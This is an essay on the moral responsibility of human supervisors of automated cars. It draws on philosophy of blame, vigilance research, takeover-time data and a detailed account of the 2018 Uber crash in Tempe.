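Some philosophers are more willing to let luck affect blame. Clarke, in *Accounting for Failure*, observes that we accept credit for our successes when we have been lucky, and he sees no clear reason to reject blame when we have been unlucky. This view is rather unfavorable to supervisors, because they would be blamed for failures without getting credit for successes. Nobody praises the driver for the 999 moments at which she would have seen a van.

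It seems better to say that the two drivers are equally blameworthy for their lapses, though probably not very, and that the woman owes other people much more, starting with an explanation and an apology. Julie Tannenbaum, whose work Clarke discusses, holds a similar view. She thinks a well-meaning person can fail to meet an obligation without doing wrong or deserving blame, which she calls "mere moral failure", though the person may have to make up for the harm. Clarke disagrees, because the victims had a claim not to be harmed in this way and can fittingly be angry with the person who harmed them.

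### Why a wandering mind is hard to blame

Many philosophers think people are responsible only for what they control and are aware of doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses what he takes to be a light switch and starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, causing her to fall. He seems blameless for her fall unless he is to blame for his ignorance.

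But common sense doesn't always require awareness for blame. Nelkin and Rickless, in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, mention people who leave their dogs trapped in the car on a hot day, or who forget to pick up something they promised to get from the store. Many of us would blame them, although they didn't realise at the time what they were failing to do. Moore and Hurd (2011), in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, are more sceptical about such blame, because a negligent person never chooses to risk harming anyone.

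Amaya, in *Agency and Mistakes*, describes a common kind of failure that he calls a slip. You decide in the morning to have a milkshake for lunch. At noon you leave the office still thinking about a paper you are writing, and you walk to the salad bar you go to almost every day. Amaya thinks habit explains this slip better than the hidden motives Freud used to explain slips. Your desires, beliefs and plans were fine, but you failed to turn them into action. Amaya calls this a "performance mistake", and he thinks the possibility of such mistakes is built into the abilities that make us agents.

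This fits the driver quite well. She meant to watch the road and never changed her mind, so her lapse needn't show that she cared too little about other people. But that doesn't clear her of blame. In *Negligence*, Amaya argues that it is much easier to justify blaming someone who failed to use a competence than someone who lacked it. He distinguishes the two by asking what would have corrected the mistake. If the person needed new information, she lacked competence. If she only needed her attention drawn to something she already knew, she made a performance mistake. The driver needed only a reminder, so she seems to have been competent.

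But this test works better for forgetting than for lapses of attention. One reminder about the milkshake is enough, but a driver may need a reminder to watch the road every ten minutes. If she can do the job only with repeated reminders, she arguably lacks the competence to do it alone.

Clarke gives an example closer to the motorway. Ann is driving an unfamiliar route to a friend's house. She is watching the road but also thinking about her work, and she has just solved a problem that had bothered her for days. She doesn't see a stop sign, hits another car and kills a passenger. She was sober, she wasn't speeding, and she cared about driving safely. Clarke still thinks she is to blame, because she was capable of paying enough attention and nothing prevented her from doing so.

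Gunnar Björnsson, another philosopher whom Clarke discusses, thinks that noticing things is a skill, and that people who fail at it deserve moral blame only if the failure shows they didn't care enough. Clarke replies that people like Ann have killed or seriously injured someone, unlike people who make mistakes on a maths quiz. That is true, but it brings back the problem of luck, because Ann's lapse would have been the same if nobody had been crossing. Clarke has more support from the public. In three studies he describes, Samuel Murray and colleagues asked people about a man who forgot to do something he had promised. Participants generally blamed him, even when the story made clear that he cared about doing it.

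Clarke could blame the supervisor less than Ann without changing his theory. He is concerned with failures to do things that are easy for the person in her circumstances, and he accepts that fatigue, stress or interference can at least partly excuse her. Ann was driving, so she had to keep steering and adjusting her speed, which gave her a reason to look at the road every few seconds. The supervisor had nothing to do, and it isn't easy to stay alert for a van for three hours, even though seeing one is easy.

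### Vigilance as a kind of self-control

In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas argue that people have control over lapses like these, even though they never choose them. By "vigilance" they mean the capacity to become aware of things that bear on what one should do. Psychologists usually use the word more narrowly, to mean keeping watch for rare events. In Murray and Vargas's example, Randy promises to buy Al some bourbon on his way to the office, but starts thinking about a paper he is writing and goes straight past the liquor store. They think Randy is to blame because he had the capacity to remember, the store was there as a reminder, and Al could reasonably expect him to use that capacity.

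They contrast Randy with Faye, who has no money and needs to support her family. She passes a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. Going in would have been easy, but she had no way of knowing about the prize, so nobody can criticise her for walking past.

The driver is more like Randy than Faye, because the driver knew what her job was and had all the information she needed once the van came into view. But Randy only had to respond to a landmark on a familiar route, while the driver had to keep herself ready for two hours and fifty minutes with nothing in particular to respond to.

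Murray and Vargas allow an excuse when the demand on a person is unreasonable, either because she had good grounds for resisting the role or because her circumstances contain "systematic, competence-defeating features". Their examples of such circumstances are dramatic. A good navigator might wrongly believe that she is in Brussels when she is in Amsterdam, or someone might force her at gunpoint to lead her group down a blind alley. But a car that dulls the attention of almost everyone who supervises it also seems to qualify, because the effect is systematic and the driver might have been competent if she had been steering.

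Their account measures competence by reliability, so a star basketball player who throws one bad pass is still competent. Likewise, a supervisor who pays attention at 999 moments out of a thousand is competent and therefore responsible for her one lapse, while a supervisor who constantly drifts off may have an excuse. This is less strange than it looks, because the unreliable supervisor may still be to blame for taking the job, or for carrying on when she knew how badly she was doing it. A competent supervisor can also be responsible for a lapse without deserving much blame for it.

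### Lapses that belong to the person and lapses that anyone would have

In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher argues that a person can be responsible for a wrong she didn't know she was doing if she had evidence that should have alerted her and her failure to notice it came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. He doesn't base this responsibility on some hidden control she had over the lapse. If someone forgets her dog in a hot car because she is preoccupied with her children's troubles, her forgetting comes from her own concerns, even though she loves the dog.

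On Sher's view, it matters why the driver's mind wandered. The lapse is hers, in his sense, if it happened because she always plans her working day at the wheel. But if her mind wandered because three hours of watching would do that to almost anyone, we learn very little about her in particular from the lapse, and the case for blaming her is much weaker. The distinction is useful but would be difficult to apply after a crash, since the two lapses look the same from outside and she may not know which kind she had.

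Business ethicists have met a similar problem on a larger scale. Psychologists use "bounded ethicality" to describe how psychological limits lead well-meaning people to make choices that conflict with their own ethical beliefs. If these limits generally keep people from living up to the principles that business ethicists recommend, and "ought" implies "can", then those principles may have no practical relevance. Kim, Monge and Strudler call this the "Radical Behavioral Challenge" and try to answer it in *Bounded Ethicality and the Principle That "Ought" Implies "Can"* (2015).

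A driver could make the same complaint about the instruction to watch the road at all times. The complaint is strong if she must go three hours without a lapse, but weak if she only has to look now, which she can nearly always do once she thinks of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two responses open to theorists, one of which is to dismiss human limits as irrelevant to what people ought to do. That response would suit Bradley's "ought" of ideals, but not the "ought" of blame.

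The other response is to take the limits into account, for example by giving her a duty either to keep a proper watch or to stop relying on the system. A driver who can't keep watch for three hours can still fulfil this duty by taking over the steering or pulling in at the next service station. But she can use this alternative only if she can tell that her attention is fading.

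## How well can people monitor a machine and take over?

Psychologists have measured how well people keep watch since the Second World War. British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were motivated and well trained, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

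In the test Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step every second. They had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that people watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. After the first half hour, people missed more of the skips, and they kept missing them. Those who had the break recovered completely. This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

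The vigilance decrement is smaller and quicker than many people assume. The National Academies put the drop Mackworth found at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. So most of the decline in the motorway driver's vigilance probably came in her first half hour. The rest of the drive may have tired her, but the vigilance decrement alone doesn't make three hours of watching much worse than 40 minutes.

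People miss many signals even at the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and about 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to slightly above half. These figures are far below the 99.9% in the example of the thousand moments. But laboratory signals are often faint and brief, while a stopped van is large and stays where it is, so the percentages are better evidence of how attention changes over time than of how often a driver would miss a van.

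Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the same thing happens in a car. Participants watched the road for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and by the end they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found it hard to stay engaged and rated the work as demanding and stressful, so their fading attention was not a sign that they were taking it easy.

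### From "didn't" to "couldn't"

After a follow-up study, Greenlee told Rice University that "the driver must stay alert and be prepared to take over" until automated cars are completely reliable, and that the research clearly shows this isn't happening (*Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers*, 2019). But an experiment in which people fail to stay alert doesn't by itself show that they couldn't have, because perhaps they could have tried harder.

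In one of Mackworth's experiments, some participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Shalev describes this as the effect of a motivating message, which suggests that people can do better if they want to. But *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption, and reports that Mackworth found no benefit from urging people to be especially attentive. Mackworth also told some participants that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals. This made no difference, which supports the view that the interruption, not the encouragement, improved detection.

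If the interruption itself restored their performance, then an instruction in the manual to stay alert at all times probably achieves very little. But the call also shows that these people could still see a skip an hour into the task. They needed a prompt, much like the driver who would have seen the van if a passenger had said "look!".

Other evidence makes it hard to put the decline down to a lack of effort or concern. The radar operators' performance declined even though they knew what a missed submarine could do. The 2025 review also describes an experiment by Melrose and colleagues in which humans went from detecting about 80% of targets to about 70% over roughly 12 minutes. Jumping spiders doing a similar task went from about 57% to 40%, which can't plausibly be explained by a loss of concern for other people's safety.

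Still, most of these figures are group averages. If detection falls from 80% to 70%, everybody may have become slightly worse, or most people may have stayed the same while a few stopped paying attention. So the average doesn't rule out that a careful person in the driver's seat would have seen the van.

### Three ways to miss a signal

Someone who misses more signals after an hour may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or she may have started to require more certainty before responding. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as hits. A person's sensitivity, written d′, is

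d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose she begins by reporting 80% of the signals and giving false alarms for 5% of the other events, so that d′ is about 2.5. An hour later she reports only 60% of the signals. If her false alarms have fallen to 1.3%, d′ is still about 2.5, and she has only become more cautious about responding. If they are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to 1.9, and she has become worse at telling signals apart from other things.

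Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these happens. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found greater caution, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found lower sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* discusses a third possibility, that people's attention lapses for a while because they look away or start daydreaming. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three. When another team applied their method to a larger set of data, it found evidence for lapses but none for lower sensitivity.

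The dispute affects what we can say in the driver's defence. If her sensitivity fell, she was less able to see the van even while she was trying. If she had a lapse, she was a competent person whose mind wandered, which is the case the philosophers argue about.

A driver who becomes more cautious about responding may have learned, correctly, that nearly everything that looks like a problem in a reliable car is harmless. Craig, a psychologist who analysed 30 published studies in 1978, argued that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are and then adjust to the real number. It would also be dangerous for the driver to stay as jumpy as she was in the first five minutes and brake for every shadow on a motorway.

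### Better machines, worse supervisors

People also miss rare things when they haven't been watching for long. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe had people search mock x-ray images of luggage. When targets appeared less often, people spent less time searching and missed a larger share of them. Some of these misses come from answering too quickly, since searchers can catch their mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last response.

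The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Nobody's safety was at stake in the game, and players had less practice at recognising the rarest items. But Stephen Mitroff, a psychologist who worked on the data, thinks many real searches resemble the game, such as looking for particular signs of cancer.

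Suppose a clerk checks 100,000 decisions made by a computer program, and catches errors as well as these players caught illegal items. If the program is wrong about 1% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors and she misses 80 of them. Now her employer buys a program that is wrong only 0.1% of the time. It makes 100 errors, and she misses 73. The program is ten times better, but almost as many errors get past her as before. Her own record looks terrible, since she used to catch more than nine errors in ten and now catches about one in four. (The calculation borrows its detection rates from a game, so it shows only how such an effect could work.)

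In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that we automate a task because people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person now gets less practice, so they are less skilled when they have to take over, which is likely to be when something unusual has gone wrong. Victor and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*: as the automation improves, drivers pay less attention to it and become less capable of resuming control.

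A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh supports the part about attention. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing when the automation failed. The researchers called this "complacency".

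The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence that people can monitor machines. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the results of Greenlee and colleagues, whose participants also had only to watch for hazards but got much worse at it. The tasks were different, though, and a failure on an instrument panel may be easier to recognise than a hazard on a road. How well people monitor a machine depends on what they are looking for, how often it occurs and what else they have to do.

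### Accepting the machine's answer

The problem for a doctor who reviews a program's recommendations is automation bias, or agreeing with the machine too readily, rather than having to wait hours for something to happen.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists, including experienced ones, became significantly less accurate. They had the image in front of them and were trained to read it, so they seem to have had both the ability and the opportunity to get it right. But they had no reason to think that this suggestion, unlike most of the others, was wrong.

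It would be unfair to call this laziness. Suppose that a radiologist working alone is right 85% of the time and the program is right 95% of the time. If she cannot tell which cases the program gets wrong, she will make the fewest mistakes by always agreeing with it. That is a sensible way to diagnose, but it makes her useless as a supervisor because she will never catch an error. She can do better only if she has information that the program lacks, or if its errors look different from its correct answers. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the reviewer, and that human oversight can also introduce mistakes.

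The EDPS mentions another reason for agreeing with a program, which has little to do with perception. A reviewer may fear the consequences of overruling the program if it turns out to have been right. The EDPS also describes a program that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict who would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on each suspect, but in practice they often followed the program. An officer might see the program's mistake and know how to correct it, but not dare to. Kant would have had less sympathy for her than for the radiologist, because fear stops her.

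These studies involve older programs, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. But if Wolfe's result carries over to checking a program's work, people will be more likely to miss each remaining error as errors become rarer.

### How long it takes to take over

Takeover time is the time between a request or need to take control and the driver's first effective action, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The most widely used figure, an average of 2.72 seconds, comes from a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover times from earlier research, mostly from simulators. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

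*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) explains that each figure in that range is the average for one condition of a study. So 19.79 seconds is how long a whole group took on average, presumably in a situation with no urgency, rather than the time of one very slow driver. The range shows how much circumstances matter, but it understates how much individual people vary.

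The spread of times within a single experiment is a better guide to individuals. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers, with nothing else to do, heard an alert in dense traffic. They took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would take about 5.9 seconds. Drivers this slow are probably more common than a bell curve would suggest, because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responders.

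Takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably professional test drivers and may have been expecting trouble.

All of these drivers got a request to take over. The woman on the motorway didn't, because her car hadn't detected that it was about to hit a van. She might do better than the drivers in the experiments, many of whom had been reading or watching videos, because she was looking at the road. But if her mind had wandered, she had to notice the van before she could start to take over. She also had to work out what was happening around her. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that regaining this awareness takes time, which a driver may not have when the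 automation fails unexpectedly.

### A time budget

We can work out what these seconds mean in metres. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the driver's takeover time and a is how hard the car brakes. At 100 km/h the car covers 27.8 metres per second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 7 metres per second every second, so the braking itself takes about 55 metres, whoever is driving.

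| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the manufacturers' reports | 1.14 s | 32 m | 55 m | 87 m |
| Average in Zhang's analysis | 2.7 s | 75 m | 55 m | 130 m |
| Slow responder in dense traffic | 5.9 s | 164 m | 55 m | 219 m |
| Slowest emergency response | 15 s | 417 m | 55 m | 472 m |

The 15 seconds in the last row is the top of the range that *Keeping the driver in the loop* gives for emergencies in partly automated cars.

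Now suppose a lorry in front of the woman changes lanes and reveals the van 100 metres ahead. To stop in time, she has to brake within 1.6 seconds. If she takes the average 2.7 seconds, she hits the van at about 74 km/h. If she brakes a second sooner, after 1.7 seconds, she hits it at about 20 km/h, and everyone may well escape serious injury. The car covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, so a driver who needs 5.9 seconds hits the van at full speed before braking.

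If the road is straight and she can see the van from 300 metres away, she has almost nine seconds. Even the slow responder in dense traffic could stop with about 80 metres to spare. She can't say that she had no time, only that she wasn't paying attention or didn't understand what she saw.

So the same driver, with the same reactions, has a very good excuse at 100 metres and a doubtful one at 300. Before blaming her, we should compare how long the van was in view with how long people actually take to respond, not how long they ought to take. Swerving might need less room than stopping, but it has its own risks. *Keeping the driver in the loop* reports that drivers can take 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over from a partly automated system.

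### Looking isn't understanding

Many people would say that the woman should at least have kept her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators reported that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Better discipline might have saved him.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* describes drivers who watched the road and still crashed. Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments, using highly reliable but imperfect automation. After half an hour, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tried explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it.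 Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

A camera tracking these drivers' eyes would have detected nothing wrong, and neither the vigilance decrement nor slow reactions can easily explain what they did. According to the researchers, the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, so they didn't understand that they needed to act.

A car with adaptive cruise control repeatedly approaches other vehicles and then slows down. Each time, the driver has to decide whether to brake or wait to see whether the car does. If she always brakes, there is little point in having the system. If she waits, she travels nearly 28 metres every second at 100 km/h, and by the time she can be sure that the car isn't going to brake, it may be too late for her to do so.

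Are the 21 drivers who crashed to blame? The other 55 didn't crash, so it was clearly possible to avoid the object, and on Vranas's broad definition all 76 were probably able to. Amaya's test, whether a person needed new information or only a reminder, is more favourable to the 21. They may have known that the car had limits, but they didn't know that it couldn't handle this object on this occasion, and they couldn't have learned this by looking at the object.

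The experiment had only 76 drivers, and people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them hit a real car. But even if the true figure on public roads is far lower than 28%, the fact that a driver was looking right at an obstacle doesn't prove that she could have stopped.

### Where people do better

On real roads, drivers routinely take over from these systems, mostly without incident, which is more encouraging than the evidence so far. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of such takeovers from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off rather than waiting for it to do so.

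Some caution is needed because pressing the brake may itself switch the system off. The recordings also start from takeovers, so they don't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't. Much of the data came from people who had chosen to install recording software in their cars and share their drives, and they may be unusually interested in how the system behaves.

Wang and Zhou also found that danger doesn't end when the driver takes control. They looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point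 about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This roughly fits the time budget, since a car takes time to slow down after the driver presses the brake.

People can also keep watch much better under the right conditions. Mackworth found that breaks and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. Warnings help too. *Keeping the driver in the loop* describes a simulator study in which drivers who got eight seconds' warning performed about as well as people who had been driving manually. But Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again when the warning comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

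Training can make monitoring easier to sustain. In a 1981 experiment described by the National Academies, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could do a detection task almost automatically. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch, and declined only on tasks that still took effort. Braking for a stopped vehicle is among the most practised things a driver does, so laboratory experiments may overstate how hard it is for her to intervene. But the radar operators were well trained too, and if Bainbridge is right, a driver who lets the car do the braking for years will gradually lose the benefit of her practice.

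Giving people more to do sometimes helps. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although people still missed many signals. But when Jerison asked people to monitor three displays, performance declined from the first signal. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had more success in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, where they improved people's monitoring by changing how the person and the machine divided the work.

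Laboratory findings may also have limited relevance to real work. *The vigilance decrement* describes much of the research as having "a degree of unreality". For example, researchers need false alarms to measure sensitivity, so they design tasks that produce many of them, whereas real supervisors may hardly ever make one. Laboratory participants also don't usually get hurt if they miss something. But the research began because men were missing submarines in a real war, so the decline in vigilance doesn't occur only in the laboratory.

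A supervisor can't control most of the things that help. The driver can't give herself eight seconds' warning or redesign the car to keep her busy. But she can take a break, and she may be able to tell when she needs one. If she struggles to stay engaged, as Greenlee and colleagues' participants did, she has some warning that she is watching less well, even if she can't tell when she will miss something.

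## What if the supervisor caused her own inability?

A supervisor who notices that she is struggling to stay alert, and carries on anyway, has partly caused her own inability to intervene. The standard example of causing your own inability is drunk driving. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) describes Dan, who gets drunk at a friend's party, drives home, and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are so slow. Even if he couldn't have braked in time by then, nobody would accept this as an excuse, because he could have stayed sober.

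Philosophers call it "tracing" when we blame a person for something he couldn't avoid on the grounds that an earlier choice of his led to it. Fischer and Tognazzini give two conditions. Dan must have had control over the earlier choice, and it must be reasonable to expect him to have known its likely results. He would fail the first condition if someone had forced him to drink, and the second if someone had spiked his orange juice and he felt normal when he got into the car.

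The earlier choice must also have been wrong. Anyone who drives to work knows their mind might wander on the way, but we don't blame them for setting out. Even getting drunk would have been fine if Dan had first given his car keys to somebody else.

Some people think we can blame Dan without tracing. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains that many philosophers adopted tracing because they think people are responsible only if they can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which a very drunk person can't do. But according to Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. On this view, we can simply say that Dan was reckless to drink when he was going to drive.

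### When the earlier choice is missing or innocent

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem to call for tracing don't meet its knowledge condition. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude and inconsiderate without ever thinking about it. When his company tells him to lay off some long-serving employees, he does it in a despicable way. We blame him, but suppose he can no longer help being like this. He made himself a jerk on purpose at 15, because he had noticed that jerks were popular with girls, and he could hardly have foreseen then that he would one day lay people off. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, change our view of what people need to know to be responsible, or accept that we are responsible less often than we think.

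Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to foresee that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk, and a 15-year-old can foresee that. He didn't need to foresee the layoffs, just as Dan doesn't need to know which pedestrian he will hit. They also doubt that Jeff can't help being rude, since we normally assume that jerks could behave better.

This is a good reply to the case of Jeff, but it depends on how broadly we describe the outcome. If the description is broad enough, almost anything is foreseeable. Anyone who accepts a job supervising a machine can foresee that something might go wrong, and this can't be enough to blame her for whatever does. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks the reply may deal with Vargas's examples without solving the larger problem. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, is more optimistic,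 and argues that tracing is much less troublesome once we look more closely at what people need to know to be responsible.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety operator. Uber required her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

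The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash using data from the car and video from a camera facing Vasquez.

| Time before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
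| 5.6 s | First detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
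| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 s | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 s later |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

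An attentive operator might have been able to stop in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of that point would have avoided the collision. An operator who saw Herzberg when the car first detected her would have had 3.5 seconds to brake. The average takeover time in Zhang's analysis was 2.7 seconds, which is too slow for the first limit but fast enough for the second. Test drivers on real roads were faster than that average.

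She also didn't need to stop the car completely. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if it had come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 versions, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get across. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a person who braked equally hard at that moment would probably have had similar results.

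It is less certain how visible Herzberg was. On the dashcam video, she appears only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres away, though the officer presumably expected to see someone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly. It probably isn't, but an operator who was already watching the road would not have needed to respond instantly.

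By the time Vasquez looked up, it was too late to intervene. She was in much the same position as Dan, except that she had made her earlier choices only seconds or minutes before. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and had looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

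Vasquez disputes this. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, which displayed a messaging program used by Uber employees.

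### What Uber removed and what it didn't check

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and a second to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who used a tablet on the dashboard. Vasquez had started her training as the second person and switched to working alone that October.

Uber also turned off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. But in Volvo's simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while Vasquez was still looking down.

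Uber's cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers before the crash. The company covered its phone ban in training and in a booklet, but didn't ask operators to sign a separate policy. It had no manager whose only job was safety.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised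 probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### Her choice or Uber's risk?

On one reading, Vasquez has no excuse. If she was watching a show, she freely chose to, and that choice easily meets the conditions for tracing. She knew that Uber banned phones and could fire people for using them, and she told investigators that operators routinely came across people crossing outside crosswalks. She only had to foresee that she might hit someone if she didn't look at the road, not that it would be Herzberg. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Like the student who went to the cinema, she can't use "ought implies can" as an excuse, because she was able to watch the road until she chose to do something else.

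On the other reading, her distraction was a predictable result of the job. The NTSB called it "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. Uber had plenty of warning, since it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018 even though it seldom checked.

Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes other warnings. In 2013 Google let employees test its self-driving cars on their way to work and told them to watch the road. The employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. Five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives in an email to put a second operator back in each car. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to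 happen eventually.

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, and months of uneventful trips could easily have convinced her that looking away was safe. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, explained her behavior this way. Boredom that evening doesn't explain much, because she started streaming before the car reached a public road, and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since she last took over. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue.

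Even so, a predictable act can still be a choice. If a shopkeeper leaves the till open all night, somebody will probably steal from it, and the thief is still to blame. The shopkeeper was careless too, but only with the shop's money, whereas Uber was careless with other people's lives. So the second reading gives us a good reason to blame Uber as well, but it only partly excuses Vasquez.

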